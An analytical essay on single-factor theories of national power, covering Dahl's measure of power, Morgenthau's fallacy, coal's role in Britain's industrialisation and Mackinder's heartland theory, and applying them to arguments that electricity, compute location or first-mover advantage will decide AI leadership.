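# Single-Factor Theories of National Power and Their Use in Arguments About AI Strategy

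## What national power is, and what a single-factor theory claims

A single-factor theory of national power claims that one resource or condition decides which states rise or win, and that everything else is secondary. Writers have made such claims about coal, leadership in invention, armies and land. The British geographer Halford Mackinder, for example, saw the interior of Eurasia as the key to world power. The debate over artificial intelligence (AI) in 2025 and 2026 included similar arguments. Some commentators hold that electricity will determine which country leads, others that the location of computing sites will, and others that the first country to build the most advanced systems will keep its lead. Each argument depends on facts about its chosen factor, but also on what its advocates mean by power and how strong a claim they are making, which they often leave vague.

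### Power as a capacity

People use the word "power" for a state's resources, its ability to influence others, and the results it gets. In the sense that matters for strategy, national power is a state's ability to get outcomes it wants from others. Resources contribute to that ability and outcomes are evidence of it, but neither is the same thing as power, because a state with a large army can still fail to influence a neighbour, and a state can get what it wants by luck.

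In *The Concept of Power* (1957), the American political scientist Robert Dahl wrote that A has power over B to the extent that A "can get B to do something that B would not otherwise do". He illustrates the last condition by imagining himself on a street corner, commanding every driver to keep to the right. The drivers all do so, but nobody would call this power, since they would have kept right anyway. A policeman who orders traffic to turn where it normally goes straight does have power over the drivers.

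Dahl then turned the idea into a subtraction. Let p₁ be the probability that B does some act x when A intervenes, and p₂ the probability that B does x when A does nothing. The amount of A's power, M, is

M = p₁ − p₂

A's power over B can be measured by how much an action by A changes the probability that B does something. If a television appeal by the president raises the chance that the Senate votes for a tax increase from 0.1 to 0.4, the president's power over that vote, by that means, is 0.3. Suppose a student has a 1 in 100 chance of reading a certain book over the holidays. If a teacher's polite request leaves that chance unchanged, the teacher has no power in the matter by that means. If a threat to fail the student raises the chance to 99 in 100, the teacher's power by that means is 0.98. The measure reaches 1 when A always gets B to do what B would never have done otherwise. It is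 negative when A's action makes B less likely to do what A wants, as when a parent's requests to mow the lawn reliably send the child off swimming.

The term p₂ is a counterfactual, an estimate of what would have happened had A done nothing. Nobody observes it directly in world politics, because the same crisis never happens twice, so every statement about a state's power contains such a guess.

The formula also ties power to a particular B and a particular x. Dahl compared a professor who can bring ten students to a Friday-afternoon examination with a police department that can stop about half the students parked near the professor's office from overstaying the limit. He thought any answer about which has more power would be arbitrary, because nobody has a valid way to combine the number of people, the kind of act and the change in probability on one scale. David Jablonsky made the same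 point in *National Power* (1997), an article in the journal of the US Army War College, where he wrote that one must always ask "power over whom, and with respect to what?" In 1979–80 the United States, for all its wealth and arms, could not rescue its citizens held hostage in Tehran. During the Arab-Israeli war of 1973 it could not persuade its European allies to let American planes refuel at NATO bases, because those governments feared for their oil supplies.

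Power is also relative to rivals. Jablonsky points out that the French army had more and better troops and weapons in 1939 than in 1919. Many observers in the late 1930s thought it was more than a match for Germany. But in 1919 it had been supreme over a defeated and disarmed Germany, while in 1939 it faced a rearmed Germany with a new way of fighting.

### Mistaking power for its results or its resources

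In *Methods of National Power Analysis*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Nicholas Kitchen (2026) warns against the exercise fallacy, the mistake of confusing power with its successful exercise. The United States did not achieve its goals in Vietnam, yet few people would say that it was less powerful than North Vietnam in the 1960s. Kitchen concludes that power is a probability of prevailing, so a single defeat does not prove that the loser was less powerful.

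The example is ambiguous. Dahl's measure here is how much American action changed the odds that North Vietnam would give up unifying the country, and Jablonsky counts North Vietnam among the states that American nuclear weapons failed to deter. Both views can be right if the United States had great power in general but little over that one question. The probabilistic view is also hard to test. If no single defeat counts against a claim of power, only a long run of cases can test it, and major wars are too rare to supply one.

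Kitchen calls the opposite mistake, confusing power with the resources behind it, the vehicle fallacy. A bottle of whiskey can cause drunkenness, but only if somebody drinks it, and the effect varies with the drinker and the company. Dahl had similarly written that the base of an actor's power, meaning everything the actor could exploit to affect someone else, is inert until the actor uses it. Conversion is the series of steps by which a state turns a resource into usable capability and then into influence. Jablonsky gives the example of Arabian oil, which didn't matter to the nomads who lived above it before anyone had industries that could use it.

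Analysts often cannot measure even the resource itself, so they use a proxy. Military spending is a common one, but Kitchen notes that cost overruns, veterans' pensions and corruption all raise it without adding any capability. Nigeria's recorded GDP rose by 89 percent in 2014 when its statisticians updated the base year of the national accounts, but the update did not make the country any stronger.

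A writer can easily make both mistakes at once by taking the winner of a past contest, listing its possessions, and declaring one of them the source of its power. This treats the victory as if it were power, and then treats the possession as if it were both.

### Morgenthau's fallacy of the single factor

Hans Morgenthau, a German-born American scholar, gave the general objection its name. His *Politics Among Nations* (1948) became a founding text of the realist school, which treats relations between states as a struggle for power. According to SuperSummary's study guide to a later edition, the book identifies nine elements of national power: geography, natural resources, industrial capacity, military preparedness, population, national character, national morale, the quality of diplomacy and the quality of government. Morale here means the determination with which a nation supports its government's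 foreign policy.

The elements of national power depend on one another. The Congo had vast deposits of high-grade uranium but gained no power from them because it lacked the industry to exploit them. A large population strengthens a state only if the state can feed it, and is otherwise a burden. Good diplomacy can partly make up for weakness in the other elements. Romania, a minor power, played a significant part in international affairs after the First World War because of its diplomats.

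Morgenthau's fallacy of the single factor is giving one element "an overriding importance, to the detriment of all the others". He had three doctrines in mind.

Morgenthau called the grander forms of geopolitics, the study of how location shapes foreign policy, "a pseudoscience erecting the factor of geography into an absolute". He accepted that geography matters. The Pyrenees protected Spain and also cut it off from developments in the rest of Europe, and Russia, with no natural barrier to the west, lay open to invasion. But he rejected the claim that geography determines a nation's fate. Jablonsky rejects it too, and mentions how Karl Haushofer and his followers in Germany turned geopolitics into a doctrine of living space that served the Nazis, but he is kinder to the field at its best. Choke points do matter, for example, as when Egypt's closure of the Straits of Tiran in May 1967 led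 to war.

Morgenthau used "nationalism" to mean explaining a country's strength by fixed traits of nation or race, which at its worst became "the racist worship of the national character". National character was also on his own list of the elements of national power. He credited Germans with discipline and Americans with inventiveness, and thought that Germany suffered in the Second World War for underrating American improvisation and technical skill. This is the weakest part of his argument. According to SuperSummary, many historians now regard national characters as stereotypes or as products of a particular period. If they are right, national character is a doubtful element of power even when it is not given too much weight.

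Militarism was the belief that a nation's power consists "primarily, if not exclusively, in its military strength". Morgenthau held that a state which puts all its effort into armed force drives its competitors to do the same, and ends up with enemies and vassals instead of friends. Nuclear weapons strengthened the case against militarism, because more warheads add no power past a certain number. Morgenthau also thought these weapons too destructive for any rational military purpose.

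Jablonsky illustrates the fallacy with four countries: Brazil with its huge territory, Pakistan with its large population, Belgium with its industry and Switzerland with its first-class army. None of them was a first-rank power when Jablonsky wrote. The examples are good, but they refute only the claim that size, population, industry or an army is enough to make a country a first-rank power. An advocate of coal or electricity may be claiming instead that no state rises without that factor, or that everyone happens to be short of it at the moment, and the examples refute neither claim.

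### Five claims that sound alike

Comparing the different claims side by side clears up much of the confusion. For example, suppose a gardener grows tomatoes for the village show and the factor is water.

1. Water matters. Given the same soil, seed and sun, plants that get more of it (up to a point) bear more fruit.
2. Water is necessary. Without it there are no tomatoes at all. A single crop grown bone dry would refute this.
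3. Water is the binding constraint now. A binding constraint is the input in shortest supply relative to need, so that more of any other input adds little for the time being. In a July drought a bag of fertiliser does almost nothing and a full watering can does a great deal. After a fortnight of rain the shortage may be of sunshine.
4. Water is sufficient. Supply it, and good tomatoes follow without anything else. Seeds scattered on wet concrete refute this one.
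5. Water decides the contest. The gardener with the most water wins the show.

These claims cannot be ranked so that each one includes those below it. Water is necessary every year, but in most years it doesn't affect who wins, because every gardener in the village has a tap. Fertiliser is not necessary, yet it could easily decide the show if only one entrant used it. Water can also decide the show without being sufficient on its own. In a drought, among gardeners with equal soil and skill, the one with a private well wins. A factor decides a contest when the contestants differ in it and the difference affects the result, which is a separate matter from how important the factor is to growing tomatoes.

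A claim that some input is the binding constraint also applies only to a particular time. A gardener who starts digging a well during a July drought may finish in September, when the plants need something else. Governments face the same problem with anything that takes years to build. Relieving one constraint usually exposes another, so the scarcity of an input today is weak evidence about who will be ahead in ten years.

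In ordinary conversation, people confuse these claims without noticing. You can't grow tomatoes without water, for example, but a seller of water tanks would benefit if customers took this to mean that the gardener with the biggest tank grows the most tomatoes.

### Why simple theories attract serious people

Morgenthau's list also has a defect, because it assigns no weights to its factors. An analyst can credit a large state's victory to its resources and a small state's to its morale or diplomacy, so almost no result could count against the list. Events could, however, contradict a prediction that the country with the most electricity will lead in AI. A single-factor claim can therefore be better science than a judicious list of nine factors, provided its author chooses the factor and how to measure it before looking at the results.

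Simple theories are also easier to remember and to act on. A minister who hears that the country is short of power stations knows what to do, but one who hears that national power has nine interacting elements does not, even though the statement is true. Kitchen concedes much of this, noting that governments need some assessment of power in order to plan and that a full account of what any one state can do threatens to overwhelm analysts with variables.

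Kitchen worries that a measure of power will replace the thing it was meant to measure, as when someone buys a fitness tracker to get healthy and ends up thinking about steps instead of health. In the Vietnam War, Robert McNamara's Pentagon treated enemy body counts and kill ratios as key measures of performance, with perverse effects on strategy. Kitchen proposes assessing power one domain at a time, where a domain is the aspect of another state's behaviour that a government wants to affect. Resources within a domain are more alike and easier to add up, especially in economic and technological matters. A single-factor claim may therefore work quite well on a narrow question, such as who can build the most computing capacity by a given year, but badly when applied to national power as a whole.

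### What an argument about AI strategy looks like

Arguments about AI strategy often take the form "X decides the race, so do Y". Some people argue that electricity decides the race, so a country should build power stations faster. Others argue that location decides it, so computing sites should be kept out of enemies' reach, or that being first decides it, so nothing should slow the leading laboratories.

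A few terms recur in arguments about AI strategy. An AI model is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers. To train a model, engineers run it on enormous quantities of text and other data while a procedure adjusts those numbers step by step to improve the output. For the largest models, this takes many thousands of specialised chips weeks or months. To run a model is to use it after training to answer a question or carry out a task. One request costs little, but the total cost rises with the number of users and the length of the tasks. Compute is the processing capacity of the chips used to train and run models. A data centre is the building or group of buildings that houses these chips and their cooling, networks and power supply. People now describe the largest data centres by the rate at which they draw electricity, measured in gigawatts. One gigawatt is a billion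 watts, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor or the average demand of about 800,000 American homes.

The word "race" implies a finishing line and one winner. Kitchen suggests asking, for any domain, whether the leader takes a disproportionate share, whether rank matters, or whether distance from the frontier matters. The answer affects how harmful it is to be behind.

A resource must also be converted into national power. Power stations supply data centres, which provide the compute to train and run models. Firms and armies then use the models, and some of that use may eventually change what other governments do. An advocate who shows that chips are idle for lack of electricity has found a binding constraint at one link in this chain, on one date. The conclusion that the country with more electricity will lead also depends on every later link holding, and on the country short of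 electricity not getting around the shortage through more efficient chips or computing sites abroad.

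## Coal and Britain's industrial lead

Between about 1760 and 1860, Britain became the first country to make goods by machine on a large scale, and the first where each generation could expect to be clearly richer than the last. Many historians attribute this Industrial Revolution to coal. In 1831 Britain's mines produced 31.5 million tons, while the United States, Germany, France and Belgium together produced 6.7 million, according to Allen's *The Transportation Revolution and the English Coal Industry, 1695–1842* (2023). The closest precedent for the claim that electricity will decide who leads in AI is this coal theory, which economists on both sides have tested quantitatively.

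### The ceiling on an organic economy

The British historian E. A. Wrigley gave the theory its fullest form. He called the world before coal an organic economy, in which nearly all the materials and energy people used came from growing plants. People ate crops, horses and oxen ate fodder, and wood heated houses and salt pans. Even metals depended on the land, because smelters burned charcoal. Plants capture less than half a percent of the energy in sunlight, so a country's energy supply depended on how much land it had and how well people farmed it.

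Writing for VoxEU, a website on economic policy, Wrigley noted that Adam Smith and David Ricardo had expected economic growth to stop and saw no way to avoid it. They reasoned that a growing economy needs more food and raw materials, so farmers must take in poorer land or work the good land harder. Either way, each extra worker and each extra pound of investment yields less, and wages and profits fall until growth stops.

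Coal is the remains of plants that grew over millions of years, so mining draws on an accumulated stock of energy instead of relying on each year's growth, as woodcutting does. In *The Path to Sustained Growth* (2016), Wrigley described the result as a change in feedback. Growth in an organic economy raised costs, which slowed further growth, but growth in a coal economy tended to make further growth easier.

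His estimates of yearly energy use in England and Wales go back to the reign of Elizabeth I. The figures here are in petajoules (a petajoule is a thousand trillion joules).

| Decade | People and animals | Firewood | Wind and water | Coal | Total | Coal's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1561–70 | 36.0 | 21.5 | 0.8 | 6.9 | 65.1 | 11% |
| 1600–09 | 40.6 | 21.8 | 1.1 | 14.5 | 78.1 | 19% |
| 1650–59 | 53.8 | 22.2 | 1.8 | 39.1 | 116.8 | 33% |
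| 1700–09 | 60.1 | 22.5 | 2.4 | 84.0 | 168.9 | 50% |
| 1750–59 | 63.4 | 22.6 | 4.1 | 140.8 | 230.9 | 61% |
| 1800–09 | 76.1 | 18.5 | 13.8 | 408.7 | 517.1 | 79% |
| 1850–59 | 117.9 | 2.2 | 26.1 | 1,689.1 | 1,835.3 | 92% |

Total energy use rose 28-fold over these three centuries, while the population rose about five and a half times. Energy from everything except coal rose only two and a half times, so the amount per person from those sources fell from about 19 gigajoules a year to about 9. Some of that fall was by choice, since people gave up firewood when coal was cheaper, but the land could not have made up the difference. Wrigley estimates that British coal in 1800 supplied as much energy as 15 million acres of woodland, in a country of 57 million acres. The clearest case is iron, which British furnaces made at a rate of about 2.5 million tonnes a year by 1850. Charcoal from half the country's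 land would have been enough for at most 1.25 million, according to an estimate cited by the Economics Observatory, a British website on economic research.

Coal could supply only heat until steam engines converted that heat into motion. Thomas Newcomen's steam engine of 1712 pumped water out of mines, and James Watt's more efficient engines went on sale in the 1770s, but in 1800 steam still provided only 35,000 of the 170,000 horsepower installed in Britain. By 1870 it provided 2.06 million out of 2.3 million. Wrigley regarded the Industrial Revolution as complete only when steam engines had replaced muscle as the main source of motion, around the middle of the nineteenth century.

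Wrigley thought coal was necessary but not sufficient, and he was less interested in how growth began than in why it did not then stop, as all earlier growth had. Two other scholars used coal to explain why some countries industrialised before others. Kenneth Pomeranz, an American historian of China, argued in *The Great Divergence* (2000) that Europe industrialised before China partly because England's coal lay close to its busiest regions, while China's lay in the north, far from the prosperous south. Overseas colonies were his other vital factor, so this is strictly a two-factor theory. Robert Allen, an economic historian, argued in a 2009 book that Britain had expensive labour and cheap coal. A machine that burned a lot of coal to save some labour would pay for itself in Britain and lose money almost anywhere else, so it was British inventors who had a reason to build one. As engineers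 cut the fuel such machines needed, they became profitable abroad too.

Allen's version therefore implies a temporary lead, which is what Britain had. Wrigley found that the advantage the country had built up over three centuries disappeared rapidly between the mid-nineteenth century and 1914.

### Cities near coalfields

Historians had argued about coal for decades with little systematic measurement. *Coal and the European Industrial Revolution* (Fernihough and O'Rourke, 2014) tests whether coal explains much of the growth that followed its use and whether it determined where industry settled, two claims that are often treated as one.

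No figures for the output of Europe's regions go back to the Middle Ages, so the study uses city populations instead. Its sample is 2,147 cities that had at least 5,000 people at some point between 800 and 1800, with populations recorded every hundred years from 1300 to 1700 and every fifty years from then until 1900. The study measures the straight-line distance from each city to the nearest of 124 major coalfields, whose positions come from a 1931 atlas. Distance is a fair stand-in for the price of coal, since proximity to a coalfield and the local coal price had a correlation of −0.74 across British and Irish cities in the 1840s.

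A simple comparison of cities in 1900 would prove little, because those near coal might have been larger for other reasons. Fernihough and O'Rourke used a method called difference-in-differences, which means measuring whether the gap between two groups changed when something new arrived. Leaving out the control variables, their equation is

ln(Popᵢₜ) = αᵢ + δₜ + β · ln(Coalᵢ) · Postₜ + εᵢₜ

Popᵢₜ is the population of city i in year t. The term αᵢ accounts for a city's permanent characteristics, such as being a capital, and δₜ accounts for growth common to all cities. Coalᵢ is the city's proximity to coal, Postₜ is 1 after a chosen date and 0 before it, and εᵢₜ is the remaining variation. The coefficient β measures the extra growth associated with being near coal once the new technology existed. The controls included distance to coasts and rivers, the ruggedness of the land, its suitability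 for potatoes and grain, and the state each city belonged to at each date.

They also ran a version that set no date for coal's effect to begin and let the effect of proximity to coal vary by period relative to 1500. The years before 1750 served as a check, because if cities near coalfields had already been pulling ahead in 1400 or 1600, something other than steam and coke must have been the cause. They found no such lead. A strong relation appeared after 1750, and it came later outside the United Kingdom, as one would expect of technology that started there. Fernihough and O'Rourke's 2021 article reports the same break.

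Mine owners may have opened coalfields because a growing city nearby wanted fuel, in which case the city would have caused the coalfield. Straight-line distance is also a crude measure of access to coal, and crude measurement usually biases an estimate towards zero. To address both problems, Fernihough and O'Rourke used an instrumental variable, which predicts the suspect factor but which the outcome cannot have influenced. They chose proximity to rock from the Carboniferous period, about 300 million years ago, when much of Europe's coal formed. They first predicted each city's proximity to coalfields from its proximity to this rock, then put only the predicted part into the population equation. Growing cities cannot have moved the rock, so the relation that remained cannot come from cities attracting mines. That relation was larger than the one estimated without the instrument.

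The method also requires that the rock affected cities only through coal. In Britain the same strata often held ironstone and fireclay, which was used to line furnaces, so part of the estimated effect may be due to those materials.

Finally, they removed the estimated coal effect from each city's population in 1900 and added up what was left. If N is the total population of the cities and N* is the 1900 total without the coal effect, the share of growth that coal explains is

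1 − (ln N* − ln N₁₇₅₀) / (ln N₁₉₀₀ − ln N₁₇₅₀)

This came to a little over 60 percent of the growth of Europe's cities from 1750 to 1900.

That figure is less solid than the break in 1750, because the share attributed to coal depends on how far away one imagines the coal to be. Fernihough and O'Rourke defined proximity as 10,000 divided by the distance in kilometres, and the logarithm of that is zero only for a city 10,000 kilometres from coal. Removing the whole effect therefore means imagining every city in Europe about as far from a coalfield as London is from Cape Town. For a city that was actually 100 kilometres from coal, imagining the coal 1,000 kilometres away instead would halve the amount removed.

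There is also evidence that coal mattered in England before 1750. *Energy Transitions in the Long Run* (Cherniwchan and Moreno-Cruz 2026) follows the populations of English counties from 1086 to 1750. It uses the Dissolution of the Monasteries, Henry VIII's seizure of Church property, as an outside event that changed who could profit from coal in different places. It estimates that by 1750 the switch from wood to coal had raised population density in the affected counties by about 28 percent. This need not contradict the European result, since England took up coal for heating far earlier than its neighbours. *The organic economy* (Warde 2024) explains that by the 1640s coal probably supplied more of England's fuel than wood and peat did. England switched because a miner could provide more energy than a woodcutter, not because it had run out of trees.

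### Britain without its coal

Clark and Jacks (2007), in *Coal and the Industrial Revolution, 1700–1869*, concluded that England's possession of coal made a "negligible contribution" to incomes during the Industrial Revolution. An earlier draft, *Coal and the Industrial Revolution, 1740-1869*, contains the calculations.

Coal output grew about twelvefold between the 1740s and the 1860s, while the price near the mines rose only moderately in real terms. Two explanations fit these facts. Miners may have kept costs down through new techniques as the easy seams ran out, or plenty of coal may have been available at about the same cost all along, with output rising because demand did. If the first is right, expensive fuel would have stifled an Industrial Revolution that relied on the mining techniques of 1740.

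Clark and Jacks used rents from more than 200 leases in north-east England to test whether landowners expected mining costs to climb steeply. If everyone expects the next mines to be deep and costly, the price of coal will rise, so the owner of a shallow, cheap seam should hold out for a high rent. In a simulation where costs were due to climb steeply, rents in the 1740s came to about 42 percent of the price of coal at Newcastle. Actual rents averaged about 10 percent. Some owners even took money to leave their coal in the ground, which nobody would have needed to offer if waiting were already the profitable choice. The Grand Allies, a cartel of colliery owners, paid £300 a year from 1734 to 1776 to keep a single colliery near the Tyne closed.

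The owners evidently expected no shortage. Clark and Jacks concluded that coal output rose because of demand from a larger and richer population, new ways of smelting iron, lower taxes and cheaper transport. Efficiency in mining rose only about 10 percent in the century to the 1860s. Because mining averaged 1.6 percent of the economy, national output in the 1860s would have been 0.2 percent lower without that improvement. Without the advances in cotton textiles, output per head would have been at least 23 percent lower.

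They then estimated what Britain would have lost without coal of its own. If the same coal had lain in Ireland or the Netherlands, the lost rents would have come to between 0.1 and 0.2 percent of national income. If all of Britain's coal had needed a sea voyage as costly as the one from Newcastle to London, the extra freight would have cost about 3.9 percent of GDP, or roughly seven years of productivity growth at the rate of the time. That would have been a real loss, but hardly enough to prevent the Industrial Revolution.

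A harder test is to suppose that Europe had no coal at all. Heating English homes with English firewood in the 1860s would have taken 25 million acres, almost all of the country's 26 million acres of farmland. Clark and Jacks agree with Wrigley about this limit, but argue that ships could have brought the wood from the forests of the Baltic and British North America. Household fuel would have cost about twice as much, a loss of some 2 percent of GDP. Industry would have added a loss of at least another 4 percent if it had kept using as much energy, though they thought it more likely that ironmaking would have moved abroad. According to Fernihough and O'Rourke, the published article puts the total loss at no more than 4 percent.

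This last exercise is the weakest part of the case. Clark and Jacks checked that foreign forests could replace the coal burned in homes, which was only about a third of the total. They called their conclusion about industry "no more than an interesting suggestion".

### Is mining the right place to look?

In *England's early energy transition to fossil fuels*, a post on the blog Soft Machines, Richard Jones objects that Clark and Jacks answered "a question which is entirely irrelevant". He argues that cheap coal mattered for its effect on other industries, and that judging it by the productivity of coal mines is like judging salt's importance to cooking by the productivity of salt mines. By the end of the seventeenth century, he notes, trades such as brewing, brickmaking, glassmaking, soap boiling and metalworking already burned large amounts of coal for heat. As late as 1800 only about a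 tenth of England's coal went to steam engines, so a historian who looks mainly at steam will date coal's importance too late.

Jones has a similar reply to the argument about Baltic timber. England may have been able to afford imported firewood in the 1860s, but by then it had already grown rich on coal. An estimate of what the imports would have cost at that point leaves out the industries that might never have started without coal.

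The objection defeats the argument from mining productivity, but only part of the argument from cost. If a fuel makes up 4 percent of a factory's costs and a substitute is available at twice the price, switching raises the factory's costs by at most 4 percent, however useful the fuel is. Joel Mokyr, an economic historian, applied this reasoning to Ireland before the Famine of the 1840s. Coal cost 100 to 150 percent more there than in Britain, but fuel was at most 4 percent of total costs outside metalworking, and lower Irish wages should have more than made up the difference. The reasoning fails where the substitute runs out, as charcoal would have done in British ironmaking.

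Even the price of coal depended on more than mining. Allen accepts that mining improved little, but points out that customers paid for delivered coal, and transport often cost several times as much as the coal at the pithead. In the 1690s a ton cost 5 shillings at Newcastle and 54 at Hitchin, north of London. Allen estimates that the efficiency of moving coal rose by 0.7 percent a year from 1695 to 1842, and by 1.7 percent a year after 1795, nearly as fast as in the cotton industry. It is debatable whether better roads, ships and canals should be credited to coal. Parliament also affected the price when mine owners in the north-east got it to forbid shipping coal down the Thames from the Oxford canal, which protected their sales to London.

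### Where growth went and what caused it

Coal can have a large effect on where industry settles but a small effect on how much industry a country has. A mill owner who can build in either of two towns will choose the one where costs are 5 percent lower. If every owner does the same, one town becomes a city and the other stays a village, yet the country would lose very little if the cheaper site did not exist. Fernihough and O'Rourke measured coal's effect on differences between towns, while Clark and Jacks estimated the loss to the country without it.

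For the same reason, the 60 percent is hard to interpret as the share of growth that coal caused. If cities near coal drew workers who would otherwise have moved to other cities, the method counts those workers as coal's contribution, even though they would have lived in cities anyway. Fernihough and O'Rourke agree that coal was not a sufficient cause and that technological progress was the underlying force. They argue that the new technology happened to need coal, so geography did much to determine who benefited.

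Where growth happens matters a great deal for national power, because power is relative to rivals. A country that gains industry at its neighbour's expense becomes stronger even if the world is no richer. But Fernihough and O'Rourke control for whatever made one country's cities grow faster than another's in each period, so their result comes mostly from comparing cities within the same state, such as Manchester and Norwich. It cannot by itself explain why Britain overtook the Netherlands.

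The Dutch are the hardest case for the coal theory. In *Coal Is the Wrong Materialism*, published in the online magazine Cato Unbound, Gregory Clark pointed out that the coal of Northumberland and Durham was as close to Amsterdam and Antwerp as to London. The Dutch could buy it by ship for little more than it cost in much of southern England, and they also had peat and wind. Yet they fell behind England, which they had led in the seventeenth century. Belgium industrialised before the Netherlands, and Mokyr did not think that Belgian coal could explain why.

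The Dutch comparison shows that being able to buy coal was not enough to industrialize. It is weaker evidence against the idea that coal determined where industry grew, because the Dutch paid roughly what Londoners paid, and Britain's main factory districts grew up where coal was much cheaper than in London. In 1842 a ton cost 4 shillings in Lancashire and 22 in Norwich. According to a review in Times Higher Education, Wrigley's explanation was that Dutch growth reached the old limit while Britain's continued because it had turned to coal. This does not explain why Dutch manufacturers did not import more coal.

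Clark goes too far in the other direction by saying that Britain would have had an Industrial Revolution without mining any coal between 1760 and 1860. Clark's reasons apply best to the early decades, when water drove the cotton mills and horses pulled the canal boats. Clark accepts that coal became important later in the nineteenth century, which is when Wrigley's ceiling would have been hardest to avoid. Coal was probably necessary for iron and steam on the scale of 1850, but England had been burning it for centuries before growth took off, so it cannot explain the timing. Coal was one reason for Britain's lead, but this advantage disappeared as other countries learned to use their own coal.

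### The coal regions after coal

The advantage did not last for the coalfields either. *Fickle Fossils* (Fritzsche and Wolf 2025) compares regions with and without coalfields in Belgium, France, West Germany, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom from 1900 to 2015. Coal regions were richer than the others until the end of the Second World War. By the 1960s they were falling behind, and their economies grew 20 percent less after 1960 than those of other regions. This estimate also uses Carboniferous rock as an instrument, so the geology linked to growth in the nineteenth century is also linked to decline in the late twentieth.

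Miners lost their jobs when very cheap oil began to arrive in the late 1950s, mostly from North Africa, even though the coal had not run out. Fritzsche and Wolf attribute up to 40 percent of the coal regions' slower growth to this shock. Low university attendance accounts for about 90 percent of the effect that coal still has on these regions' incomes, since they did not build up the skills that newer industries needed. Coal regions that already had many towns before industrialisation coped best. Fritzsche and Wolf think these places had a wider mix of trades and more skilled people to fall back on, while towns that had grown up around a mine had little else.

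## Mackinder's heartland and the record of geographic forecasts

Coal gave the regions that had it an advantage, which faded when fuel became cheap to move. Some writers on geopolitics make the larger claim that a region's location can let it command others. The best-known version is Mackinder's *The Geographical Pivot of History* (1904), a lecture to the Royal Geographical Society in London. By 1962, most British and American studies of global strategy rested on Mackinder's theories "in whole or in part", according to a New York University professor quoted in RealClearHistory's *Geographic Pivot of 21st Century* (2017).

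### From horses to railways

Mackinder's argument is about how easily armies and goods can move. Rain comes from the ocean, so the middle of Eurasia is dry. Its great rivers, such as the Volga, the Ob and the Lena, empty into salt lakes or the frozen Arctic, so ships from the open sea cannot enter them. Mackinder put this closed interior at about 9 million of Eurasia's 21 million square miles and called it the pivot area. Much of it was grassland, which suited horses and camels. For a thousand years Huns, Avars, Magyars, Mongols and others rode out of it to attack the farming peoples around the edge.

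European sailors ended the riders' advantage by finding the sea route round Africa to India. Ships could now reach every ice-free coast of Eurasia, while Britain, Japan and the Americas lay beyond the reach of any land power.

Railways, Mackinder thought, would shift the balance back. Sea freight was cheap, but dockers and warehousemen had to handle the goods four times: at the factory, the export wharf, the import wharf and the inland warehouse. A train could run straight from factory to warehouse with only two handlings. If h is the cost of one handling, s the sea freight, r the rail freight inland from the port and R the freight for the whole journey by rail, the sea route is cheaper wherever

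4h + s + r < 2h + R

The value of r rises with distance inland, until the two sides are equal and goods from overseas lose their advantage. Mackinder expected railways to cover Asia early in the twentieth century, and a vast economy to grow there that ocean trade could not reach.

Russia already occupied the pivot area. If it expanded over the surrounding lands, it could use the resources of a continent to build fleets, and "the empire of the world would then be in sight". Mackinder thought this might happen if Germany allied with Russia. He thought the sea powers should respond by landing armies in France, Italy, Egypt, India and Korea, which would force the pivot power to spend on soldiers instead of ships.

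Mackinder was careful about causes in the lecture. "Man and not nature initiates, but nature in large measure controls," he said, and the balance of power at any time also depended on the numbers, equipment and organisation of the competing peoples. He was bolder in *Democratic Ideals and Reality* (1919), which he wrote for the statesmen settling the First World War. He now called the interior the Heartland, and Europe, Asia and Africa together the World-Island. "Who rules East Europe commands the Heartland," he wrote, adding that whoever ruled the Heartland commanded the World-Island, and whoever ruled the World-Island commanded the world.

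Eastern Europe came first in Mackinder's argument because it was the more developed end of the Heartland, from which a well-organised state could take over the rest. He believed Germany had come close to doing so, and might have gained the whole Heartland before Britain and America saw the danger if it had stayed on the defensive against France and sent its main force against Russia. He advised the peacemakers to leave a balance in Eastern Europe between Germans and Slavs, each truly independent.

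### Three strategies from one map

Alfred Thayer Mahan, an American naval officer, had already argued for the importance of sea power in *The Influence of Sea Power upon History* (1890). He studied the European wars of 1660 to 1783 and credited Britain's success to its navy. He argued that goods moved more cheaply by water than by land, and that a fleet that defeated the enemy's main fleet could use the sea lanes while denying them to the enemy. He urged the United States to build battleships, acquire overseas bases and control a canal through Central America. Mackinder accepted this account of naval strategy but thought sea power's dominance was ending.

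Nicholas Spykman, a Dutch-born political scientist at Yale, used Mackinder's map but concluded that Eurasia's coasts mattered more than its interior. *The Geography of the Peace* (1944), published after his death, focuses on the coastal belt from Western Europe through the Middle East and India to China, which he called the rimland. It had most of Eurasia's people and the better farmland, and armies could reach it by land or sea. The interior was thinly populated and hemmed in by ice, desert and mountains. Spykman argued that whoever controlled the rimland would rule Eurasia, and through it the world. He wanted the United States to keep allies in Europe and Asia in peacetime, so that no single power could unite the coasts.

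Mahan advised building fleets, Mackinder advised keeping Eastern Europe divided, and Spykman advised holding the coasts. They agreed on the physical geography but disagreed about things that maps don't show, such as whether trains would outperform ships and how much industry Siberia could support.

### The forecast against events

Mackinder had offered the Russian army in Manchuria as evidence of what railways could do for land power. The geographer Robin Butlin notes that the Japanese navy attacked the Russians at Port Arthur within a fortnight of the lecture. Japan went on to win the war. This was an early and perhaps unfair test, since Mackinder had admitted that the Trans-Siberian railway was still a "single and precarious" line.

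Mackinder's 1919 formula allows a stricter test. In 1942 Germany ruled almost all of Eastern Europe, including Ukraine, but it did not gain command of the Heartland. The Soviet army captured Berlin in 1945.

The Soviet Union then held both Eastern Europe and the Heartland for more than forty years. According to the formula, it should have commanded Europe, Asia and Africa, but it never controlled Western Europe, Japan or India. China, its ally in 1950, fought it along their border in 1969. The Soviet Union lost Eastern Europe in 1989 and broke up in 1991, although the Heartland still had its plains, oil and metals.

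Mackinder's defenders can reply that the forecast was a warning and that the Americans acted on it. Classics of Strategy, a website on strategic thought, traces his influence on containment, the American policy of using alliances and bases to stop Soviet expansion. If containment prevented the outcome Mackinder warned about, the fact that it never happened doesn't prove him wrong. The places he listed in 1904 also hold up fairly well. American troops were stationed in South Korea and Italy for most of the Cold War, and in France until the 1960s. Egypt and India fit less well, since India stayed out of the alliances and Egypt bought Soviet arms for years.

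This reply successfully defends Mackinder's lecture, though not his formula. He said in the lecture that world empire would be in sight only if the pivot state first expanded over the lands around it, and he judged the Russia of 1904 weaker than those lands combined. With that condition, the theory amounts to the claim that a state that conquered most of Eurasia would be extremely powerful, which hardly anyone disputes. Holding the Heartland is then not sufficient for dominance, and it is not obviously the deciding factor. And if a Soviet victory would have confirmed the theory, while the Soviet defeat is taken to show that its readers acted wisely, no outcome of the Cold War could have counted against it.

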